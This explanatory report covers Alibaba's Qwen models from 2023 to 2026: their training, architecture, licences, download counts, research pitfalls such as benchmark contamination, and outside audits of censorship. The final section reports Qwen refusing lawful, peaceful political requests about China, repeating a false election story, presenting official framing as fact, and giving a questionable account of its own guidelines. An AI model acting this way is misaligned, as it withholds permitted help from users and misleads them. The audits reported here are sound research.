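# Alibaba's Qwen language models, 2023 to 2026

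## What is Qwen, and how did it develop from 2023 to 2026?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba. Most are large language models, programs that read and write text, and many of the newer ones also take in images, video or sound. Alibaba launched the first as a chatbot in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen. "Qwen" is short for Qianwen, which means "thousands of prompts" in Chinese, according to *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The name now covers a chatbot app, the paid models on Alibaba's cloud and more than a hundred models that anyone can download.

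A language model's basic skill is predicting the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. It stores what it has learned in parameters, adjustable numbers that developers count in billions (B) or trillions (T). The first and longest phase of training produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, turns it into a model that follows instructions. Alibaba makes both open-weight and proprietary models. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for download, usually without the training data or the full training code. A proprietary model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay to use it there.

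### From test launch to Qwen2.5

The April 2023 launch was a limited test. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in August and opened the chatbot to the public in September, after Chinese regulators cleared it. A 14B model followed within weeks and a 72B model in December.

The first Qwen, which some accounts describe as "based on" Meta's open-weight Llama models, used a modified Llama architecture (the plan of calculations that turns input into output) but had its own weights, trained by Alibaba. Bai and colleagues added bias terms in the attention layers, among other changes, and built a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens with extra Chinese characters and words. They trained the 1.8B model on 2.2 trillion tokens, the 7B on 2.4 trillion and the 14B on 3 trillion, drawing on web pages, encyclopaedias, books and code, much of it in English and Chinese. On MMLU,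 a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the 14B model scored 66.3, against 55.0 for Meta's Llama 2 at 13B and 69.8 for Llama 2 at 70B. It still trailed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September, both in sizes from 0.5B to 72B, alongside specialised models for code, mathematics, images and audio. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, which implies about 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The training set therefore grew twelvefold between the first 14B model and Qwen3.

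Some of that growth came from text written by models. For Qwen3, the team had Qwen2.5 models write textbooks, questions and answers, and code. It also used a Qwen2.5 vision model to extract text from large numbers of PDF documents. Each method yielded trillions of tokens. Language coverage rose from 29 languages and dialects to 119.

### How Qwen3 learned to answer with or without written reasoning

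In November 2024 Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This helps on hard mathematics and wastes time on easy questions, and a developer who wanted both behaviours had to run two models. Qwen3, released on 28 April 2025, put them in one. The two largest versions, a 32B model and the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages of training after the base model was ready:

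1. The team collected problems in mathematics, code and logic with answers that a program or a reference solution could check. They threw out problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve without written reasoning. QwQ-32B then wrote candidate solutions, and the team removed those that were wrong, repetitive or plainly guesses. A short round of fine-tuning on what remained gave the model the habit of reasoning in writing. The team kept it short on purpose, to leave room for the next stage.

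2. Reinforcement learning came next. The model made many attempts at each of 3,995 problems, a checker marked the results, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Over 170 training steps the flagship's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

3. The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples. Some had written reasoning, which the stage-two model had itself produced. Others went straight to the answer and covered tasks such as translation, creative writing and role-play. The direct examples kept the place where reasoning would go but left it empty, and a flag in the prompt indicated which kind of answer to give.

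4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using software tools. Fixed rules supplied some of the rewards. Others came from a model that compared answers with a reference, or from one trained on human preferences.

After stage three, the software can switch reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and the model continues from there with its answer. Users can also set a budget for the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches that length, the software cuts it off and adds a sentence instructing the model to answer now. The team had not trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, but they report that this ability emerged from mixing the two kinds of example, and that scores rose steadily as the budget grew.

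Alibaba trained the six smaller Qwen3 models by distillation instead of the four stages. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The students first learned from answers that the large models had written in both modes. Then each student wrote its own answers, and training adjusted its probabilities for each possible next token to be closer to the teacher's. This second phase corrects mistakes in the student's own writing, which training only on the teacher's text would not do. According to the team, distillation gave better results than the four stages would have at this size, in about a tenth of the computing time.

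### What "A22B" means

The flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is named for its 235 billion parameters and the 22 billion of them, about 9%, that it uses for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of each layer's parameters sit in 128 separate blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks eight of them for each token. Eight is only about 6% of the experts, but the overall share of parameters used is higher because other parts of the model, such as attention, run for every token.

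This saves computation. It does not save memory in the same way, since the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model takes up 470 GB, more than many ordinary servers can hold on their AI chips. Alibaba's later models have mostly used a smaller share of their parameters for each token:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share | Memory at two bytes each |
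|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235B | 22B | 9% | 470 GB |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | 2.4T | 95B | 4% | 4.8 TB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125B | 6B | 5% | 250 GB |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4T | 71B | 3% | 4.8 TB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35B | 3B | 9% | 70 GB |

The last three also have extra look-up tables, which the figures don't include. Users can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely, though this may reduce quality. For example, the programmer Simon Willison ran a 72.5 GB version of Flash-Next on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine from NVIDIA (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

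### A change of leadership and a crowded 2026

By the end of 2025, Alibaba had released its first model with more than a trillion parameters, the proprietary Qwen3-Max. It released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Junyang Lin, the technical lead of the Qwen models, resigned in March. Lin had worked on them from the beginning, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists Lin among the core contributors. Two other executives had already left that year, and some observers feared that Alibaba would turn away from research and open models. The company said it would continue to release open models. Lin has since founded an AI company in Shanghai, with money from Alibaba's rival Tencent.

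Later in March, Alibaba gathered its AI work into a new unit, Alibaba Token Hub, under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. The unit includes the Qwen app, the business that sells access to models, and the former Tongyi Laboratory, which develops the models. Zhou Jingren, an author of both the 2023 and 2024 reports, became chief AI architect and leads the renamed laboratory.

Alibaba kept up its pace of releases, with Qwen3.6 in April and the proprietary Qwen3.7-Max in May. In July, days after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had drawn worldwide attention with its Kimi K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and called it "second only to Fable 5", Anthropic's leading model at the time. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*, pointed out that Alibaba published no test results with that claim. When it launched the model on 3 August, Alibaba (2026) reported fifth place in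 Text Arena and second in Vision Arena, public rankings in which users vote between answers from competing models. It also described an internal test in which Qwen3.8-Max worked on a software project for 16 days without human help.

The weights followed on 12 August under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Unlike the cloud model, the download handled only text and lacked the million-token input, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which came out two days later, kept all its abilities.

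### Making long inputs cheaper

On 26 August Alibaba published another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to preview Qwen4's architecture. Its main purpose was more efficient processing of long inputs, such as a large codebase or the record of an AI agent's work over many hours.

In a standard language model, attention layers compare each token with every earlier one. Doubling the input's length therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the stored record of earlier tokens also grows. The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes two replacements for these layers.

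Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer slightly weakens the old contents, looks up what the memory already holds for that kind of token, and writes in only the difference between that and the new information. The millionth token therefore takes the same amount of computation as the hundredth, but a memory of fixed size cannot keep every detail of a long text.

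Every fourth layer therefore retains access to the whole input, through what Alibaba calls Qwen Sparse Attention. A small component called the indexer averages earlier tokens in short blocks and scores each block for its relevance to the current token. The layer then runs the full attention calculation on only the highest-scoring blocks. *GateSight* (2026), an outside study of how to reduce such models' memory use, gives the block size as four tokens, so the indexer makes about a quarter of the comparisons that a token-by-token search would need. The indexer's computation still grows with the square of the input length.

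There is decent evidence that the first replacement preserves quality. The team trained three 25B models on the same data and compared them on nine benchmarks. The model with Gated DeltaNet in three of four layers averaged 53.8, against 49.9 for the one with full attention throughout. The comparison did not include sparse attention, which the team added late in Flash-Next's training.

Alibaba measured sparse attention as 7.6 times faster than full attention at reading a million-token input and 4.9 times faster at writing the output. These figures cover only the attention calculation, so the gain for the whole model is smaller. NVIDIA's guide to the model cites Alibaba for the same figures.

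Flash-Next also has 51 billion parameters in look-up tables for short runs of tokens. The tables sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the AI chip and add almost no computation. Using about a ninth of the training computation, the base model beat a 397-billion-parameter predecessor on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others.

### Where Qwen4-Max stands

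Qwen4-Max uses the same ideas at full scale. Alibaba opened a limited preview on 11 November 2026 and general access on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, plus another 328 billion in look-up tables, according to Deutscher's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (2026). It reads text, images and video, up to a million tokens at a time, and replies in text. Alibaba has not released the model's weights.

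Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company's own charts are less one-sided. Qwen4-Max beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 75.7 to 74.2 on the coding test DeepSWE. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Kimi K3.1 reached 67.2 and Opus 5.5 reached 59.6, while Alibaba's model got only 48.5.

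Qwen4-Max scores below the leading models in independent tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines scores on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions into one index. Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of it, which makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically for the test. Qwen4-Max has 43 points, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version of the index in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. The gap to the top has probably widened since. Schock (2026), in *Qwen4-Max*, a German news item written with AI assistance, puts the Western leaders at 60 to 65 by the day of the launch.

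The model does better at building web pages. It came sixth in Code Arena's web development ranking, directly behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to 一水 (2026) in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*.

Qwen4-Max's clearest advance is in cost. It scored nine points higher than Qwen3.8-Max in the Artificial Analysis index, while the cost of running the tests fell by about 67%, as 一水 also reports. Alibaba's internal test of office work shows a similar drop, from an average of $4.43 a task to $1.67. Part of the saving comes from lower prices. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the September version of Qwen3.8-Max at $2 and $6. The new model also used up to 35% fewer tokens in Alibaba's test. Together, these two changes would roughly halve the cost. Much of the remaining saving may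 come from a steeper discount on cached input (text the system has already processed), which Schock puts at 70%.

Alibaba had said at the launch that smaller open models would follow. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B were available by 4 December under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model accepts text, images and video, and takes more than a million tokens of input. Qwen3 introduced the option to turn reasoning on or off, and Qwen4-35B-A3B replaces it with four levels of effort and an off setting. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, its 35 billion main parameters would take up about 18 GB, small enough for a well-equipped personal computer.

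## Why do so many developers build on Qwen, and what do the counts measure?

凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) reported on 1 December that developers had uploaded more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen to Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing open-weight models. A derived model is made from another by further training, merging or compression. No other family has as many, most likely because Alibaba offers capable small models in many sizes and updates them often. Permissive licences and wide language coverage also help, and Meta's Llama, the earlier favourite, has faded. The counts are good evidence of what developers experiment with, but much weaker evidence of what people use.

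### What the licences permit

Alibaba has released its open models under several licences. These are the main ones:

| Licence | Examples | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Qianwen | Qwen-7B, 14B and 72B (2023), Qwen2-72B (2024) | Commercial use, but a company whose product has over 100 million monthly users must ask Alibaba for a licence |
| Qwen Research | Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | Research and evaluation only |
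| Apache 2.0 | All open Qwen3 models (2025), Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B (2026) | Commercial use, modification and redistribution, as long as the licence and notices stay with the model |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (2026) | Commercial use, but some AI businesses with over US$50 million in revenue in 12 months need a separate licence |

The Tongyi Qianwen licence also forbade developers to use a model's output to improve language models outside the Qwen family. Apache 2.0 has no such rule and no user threshold. 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that companies can use the newest open model commercially for free.

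The US$50 million condition applies to businesses that sell access to a hosted model or offer an "AI work assistant", according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. eWeek, the trade publication Forkast and the American hosting company Vercel all say the condition requires a separate licence from Alibaba. Some summaries instead call it revenue sharing, and Alibaba could still ask for a share of revenue as the price of the licence. The condition mainly affects companies that could compete with Alibaba's cloud by hosting its model, and does not affect most developers.

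The new licence is a break with Apache 2.0, as Forkast presents it, when compared with Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Before those models, Alibaba often put its largest open models under its own licences and the smaller ones under Apache 2.0, as it did with Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3.8 followed this older pattern. Its 27B model has the Apache licence, while the larger Flash-Next has another of Alibaba's own licences, Qwen Community 1.0.

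### Which flagships were closed

Some coverage of Qwen4-Max, including the summary of Stan's article, presented its closed weights as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. In fact, most of the models that Alibaba has sold under the "Max" name were closed:

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed |
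| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, without some features of the cloud version |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, and the Qwen team described it on its download page as the first open release of a Max-class model. Alibaba returned to its usual practice of not releasing Max models openly with Qwen4-Max. The confusion may come from the word "flagship", which the team has also used for the largest open model of a series, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B.

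### How Hugging Face counts derivatives and downloads

When developers upload a model to Hugging Face, they can name its parent model in the description. Hugging Face uses this field to count derivatives. The count includes fully fine-tuned models, merges, compressed copies and adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. Each upload counts as one, whether it is a company's finished product or a hobbyist's compressed copy.

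Many of the derivatives are compressed copies. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives. It also counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If the first figure includes all of these conversions, they make up about 19% of it. Alibaba had published only 54 of the conversions.

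Totals also depend on what is counted. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August, Alibaba counted more than 300,000, which appears to include models on ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face.

The parent field can also omit a model's earlier origins. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on the output of its own R1 model. Downloads of the resulting model appear under DeepSeek's name, and a developer who builds on it may list only DeepSeek's model as the parent.

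Downloads are even harder to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the servers that hold a model's files. An automated software test that fetches a small model a thousand times therefore adds a thousand downloads, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines adds one. Automated requests particularly inflate the figures for small models, and Qwen has many of those. But Hugging Face's count also misses downloads from ModelScope.

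### When Qwen passed Llama

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and removed unexplained spikes from the older download data. They counted derivatives only if they had more than five downloads, and left out copies that only convert a model for use on personal computers. By their count, Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025.

| Measure | Date | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
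| Total downloads | September 2025 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million |
| Total downloads | March 2026 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million |
| Share of new derivatives | February 2026 | 69% | 11% |
| Total derivatives, including compressed copies | August 2026 | 151,448 | about 32,000 |

The last row comes from Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The report gives Qwen 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, which implies the figure of about 32,000. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives.

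Qwen took the lead in new derivatives before it led in downloads, though the exact month is uncertain. Lambert and Brand's data show Qwen ahead in June 2024, but they attribute that spike mostly to spam. Meta's share then peaked at 44% in August 2024. The lasting shift to Qwen began with Qwen2.5 that September, and from May 2025 Qwen had about 40% or more of new derivatives. By February 2026 Chinese models had 70%, and almost all of that share was Qwen's.

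More recent download figures are much larger. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) cites an August report from Hugging Face that puts Qwen downloads at 2.045 billion in 2026 alone, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These figures aren't directly comparable with Lambert and Brand's, which exclude some kinds of model, such as those that only help to search text.

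Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen. Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen had reached this number within six months, while China Daily, a state-run newspaper, called it a cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading fits better, because Qwen's about 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, the several hundred million from earlier years and the downloads from other sites would add up to roughly 3 billion.

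### What neither count shows

Qwen's lead depends heavily on small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6B to 8B parameters, together with their compressed versions, had 32.9 million downloads. That was about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined, according to Lambert and Brand. Among models above 250B, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads. Among models from 100B to 250B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May, compared with 4.4 million for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

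Qwen was first in downloads but not in paid use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models and records how many tokens each one processes. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens processed by that month's ten most-used open models, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%. Counting only the top ten models undercounts a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over many models. OpenRouter's customers are also a small and unusual part of the market.

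Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. Their argument seems right for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, which appears in both sets of data, but it is less convincing for the ranking of individual companies.

Alibaba earns nothing directly when someone downloads an Apache-licensed model. Some developers who download one may later become customers of its cloud, but neither count measures how many do.

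### Why developers choose Qwen

Hugging Face's August report attributes Qwen's popularity with developers to its regular releases, range of sizes and Apache 2.0 licence, according to The AI Wire. The evidence is strongest for the range of sizes. Among Hugging Face models of known size, those under 1B parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100B for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*. Several other Chinese developers now publish mostly very large models, which few people can run or afford to fine-tune. Alibaba covers the whole range, so a developer can test an idea on a 0.6B model and then move to a larger one in the same family.

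Licences probably matter less than their reputation suggests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has a non-commercial research licence, yet it had 89.4 million downloads by May 2026, the third most among models with 1B to 5B parameters. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, had a permissive Apache 2.0 licence in 2023. Mistral's share of new derivatives was 57% that December, but by February 2026 the share for all of Europe was 4%. A permissive licence may be close to essential for a company that plans to sell a product, but it is not enough to make a model popular.

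Frequent releases help. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that many of them use Qwen by habit, not only when a new model comes out.

Llama's decline widened Qwen's lead but did not start Qwen's rise. Qwen was already gaining in late 2024, when Llama was still the most popular family. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and it did not become popular. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama still kept about a tenth of new derivatives, mostly because of its older models.

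Language coverage matters most outside the largest markets. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built earlier versions of its Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages on Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it announced a version based on Qwen3-32B and trained further on text from the region. Alibaba listed 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, while Meta listed eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, of which only Thai is from Southeast Asia. Alibaba has since raised its figure to 201. AI Singapore's choice shows why a regional developer might prefer Qwen, but such projects are too few to explain the overall numbers.

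### Why results on Qwen can mislead researchers

凤凰网 reports that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones three to one at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences. Qwen became a common choice for studies of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Two studies from 2025 showed that results from one Qwen model could be badly misleading.

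Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with different kinds of reward and then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The wrong-answer and random rewards did little for Llama or for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse.

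Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often worked through problems by writing Python code, without running it, and that these answers were more often right. Training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with false rewards. They traced the effect of random rewards to a rule in the training method that limits how far each update can change the model. The rule happens to favour answers that the model already tends to give. When they switched it off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

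In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the model had been trained on the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, it reproduced none. This is strong evidence that its training data included MATH-500 questions.

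They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random and wrong ones did not. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, so this test can't fully separate the effect of memory from that of the coding habit Shao and colleagues described, and both may have contributed.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argued, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had underestimated how well their models did before training, for example because of how they set up the prompts. If they are right, some of the apparent gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. The 21.4 points from random rewards and the 29.1 points from correct rewards would then both be overestimates of any improvement in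 mathematics.

Given these studies, researchers need to test new training methods on at least one other model family, and on problems newer than the model. A paper that reports gains only for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is weak evidence that its method works. The studies do not show that reinforcement learning fails on Qwen, or that later Qwen models have the same flaw.

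## What have outside tests found about Qwen's censorship and security?

Qwen models refuse many requests about Chinese politics and answer others with false or one-sided accounts. Academics, a think tank and a press-freedom group have found this in versions up to Qwen3.8. How much of this a user notices depends on the language, the type of question and whether the model runs on Alibaba's servers. The evidence on security is thinner. The best-known finding is one attempted upload to a server in Beijing, probably a leftover from training.

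### What Chinese rules require

Chinese regulation is the most likely cause of the censorship. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image. An AI service must also register with China's internet regulator before its public launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

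A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these demands into tests with pass marks. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describe the main ones:

| What the provider tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | At most 5% illegal or "undesirable" content |
| At least 4,000 items from each body of training data, sampled by hand | At least 96% acceptable |
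| 1,000 random questions, with a bank of at least 2,000 to draw on | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Under 5% refused |

A model that refused every question about Chinese history or culture would not meet the last pass mark, so developers have a reason to train acceptable answers as well as refusals. The range of forbidden topics is still wide. In a companion set of test questions, Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute class "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

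The interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there. Alibaba has to comply with them for its chatbot in China, but a German company that runs downloaded Qwen weights for German customers does not.

It is less clear whether the rules cover publishing weights. Ryan and colleagues read them broadly, writing that providers must get their models, including open ones, through ideological tests before release. The question may make little practical difference, because Alibaba uses closely related models in its Chinese services and so has good reason to train its models to pass before it publishes anything.

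### Refusals, false answers, omissions and official framing

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group, asked three Chinese chatbots, including Qwen, about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017. According to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, none gave any information about him.

A false answer can mislead a user more than a refusal does. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) asked chatbots about a false story that Taiwan was withholding voting notices before a recall election. Qwen confirmed the story in Mandarin.

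Omission is harder to spot, because every sentence in an answer may be true. When Lin and Sadeghi asked about Sandy Cay, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, Qwen and four other Chinese chatbots left out the Philippines' position.

Official framing means presenting the Chinese government's view or vocabulary as neutral fact. Qwen told Reporters Without Borders (RSF) that the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang were "education and vocational training centres" and that reports of concentration camps were "baseless speculation". An answer can therefore be both false and officially framed.

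The Axios article *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes a test in which the China Media Project, a research group, got Qwen3 to explain how it answers questions about China's reputation. The model wrote that it had to "follow specific guidelines" to keep the answer positive. This is weak evidence that Qwen3 was given such guidelines, since models can produce false explanations of their own behaviour, but it is consistent with the answers other testers received.

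### What five audits found

Two academic studies from 2026 tested newer versions of Qwen. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models have learned facts that they withhold. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond differently to the same political request when it concerns China. The table lists both studies with the three earlier audits.

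| Audit | Qwen version | Test and languages | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Sadeghi, July 2025 | Qwen chatbot | 10 false claims, in English and Mandarin | Claim repeated, debunked or not answered | 60% failure in English and 67% in Mandarin, for five chatbots together |
| RSF, 2025 | Qwen chatbot | Over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, in Chinese, English, French and Japanese | Description of the answers, no score | Refusals or the official line in every language |
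| Ryan and colleagues, December 2025 | Qwen3 VL | 200 images, with prompts in English and in Simplified and Traditional Chinese | Refusals, missing keywords and differences in meaning | Strongest signs of censorship of any model tested |
| Casademunt and colleagues, March 2026 | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-397B | 90 questions in English | Honesty from 0 to 100, and facts mentioned or contradicted | Qwen3.5 scored below 30 for honesty |
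| Liu and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 216 political requests and 12 controls, in English and Chinese | Refused or helped | In English, 70.8% refused about China and 12.5% about other countries |

These results do not show whether Qwen became more or less censored over time, because each audit measured something different. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. Their scores therefore show how poor the answers can be, but give little indication of how often an ordinary user would get a poor one.

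Ryan and colleagues told each model its name and developer before showing it a picture. They note that this encouraged answers that complied with regulations, so it may have produced more censorship than normal use would. They also found clear signs of moderation in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues have the strongest design. They wrote sets of requests that differed only in the cities and government named. In one set, a citizen asks for help with a campaign on pension reform in Chengdu and Xi'an, in Paris and Toulouse, or in two invented towns. Every request was lawful and peaceful. Qwen3.8 Max refused far more often when the cities were Chinese, whereas a model that was only cautious about politics should treat all three versions alike.

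American models also refused requests about China more often than requests about other countries, but the gap was smaller. They refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of the others.

Qwen3.8 Max also refused requests to organise other people 42 percentage points more often than requests to research or write something alone. Together, the four Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of a government and 41.7% of requests to criticise a government without involving others. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

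However, a high refusal rate alone does not show censorship. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 58 harmful political requests on subjects such as election manipulation and military coups. Qwen3.8 Max refused 87.9% of them, the same share as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### How to read a refusal rate and an error rate

In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.8 Max refused 51 of 72 requests about China (70.8%) and nine of 72 about foreign countries (12.5%). Two AI reviewers labelled each answer, and people checked a sample of 480 answers from all the models tested.

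Lin and Sadeghi's "fail rate" combines refusals with false answers. Their percentages fit 150 answers in each language, or 30 from each of the five chatbots:

| Outcome | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 60 (40%) | 63 (42%) |
| Gave no answer | 30 (20%) | 37 (24.67%) |
| Debunked the claim | 60 (40%) | 50 (33.33%) |
| Failed (the first two rows together) | 90 (60%) | 100 (66.67%) |

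The chatbots gave false answers to 40% of all prompts and to 50% of the 120 English prompts they answered, so the 60% fail rate is not the share of answers that were false. These figures combine all five chatbots, and the rates for Qwen alone could be higher or lower.

### Why the app, the cloud service and the download differ

Developers can train a model to refuse some questions, but this training sometimes fails, and internet censorship researchers Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues say it may not be reliable enough for strict information control. Chinese services can also add a separate filter that checks the user's question or the model's answer. RSF saw what looks like such a filter in DeepSeek's chatbot, which began to list Chinese Nobel laureates and then deleted the whole answer when Liu Xiaobo's name started to appear.

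Alibaba's paid cloud service also has a filter that can return an error message instead of an answer. Liu and colleagues counted these errors as refusals, so some of the 70.8% may come from the filter rather than from Qwen3.8 Max itself.

Running a downloaded Qwen model avoids Alibaba's filter but not the effects of the model's training. Ryan and colleagues found evidence of both filtering and training effects. Chinese models refused more often when the researchers reached them through companies based in Singapore than through American ones, but they still refused some requests on the American services.

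Censorship is therefore probably heaviest in the Chinese app and lightest in a downloaded model. None of the five audits ran the same version of Qwen in all three ways, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Why Chinese and English give different results

RSF found nearly the same behaviour in every language it tried, as did Lin and Sadeghi. Ryan and colleagues, however, found a difference between English and Chinese when they showed models pictures related to the Tiananmen Square massacre. Most models gave similar descriptions in English, but the descriptions diverged more in Chinese, particularly Qwen's.

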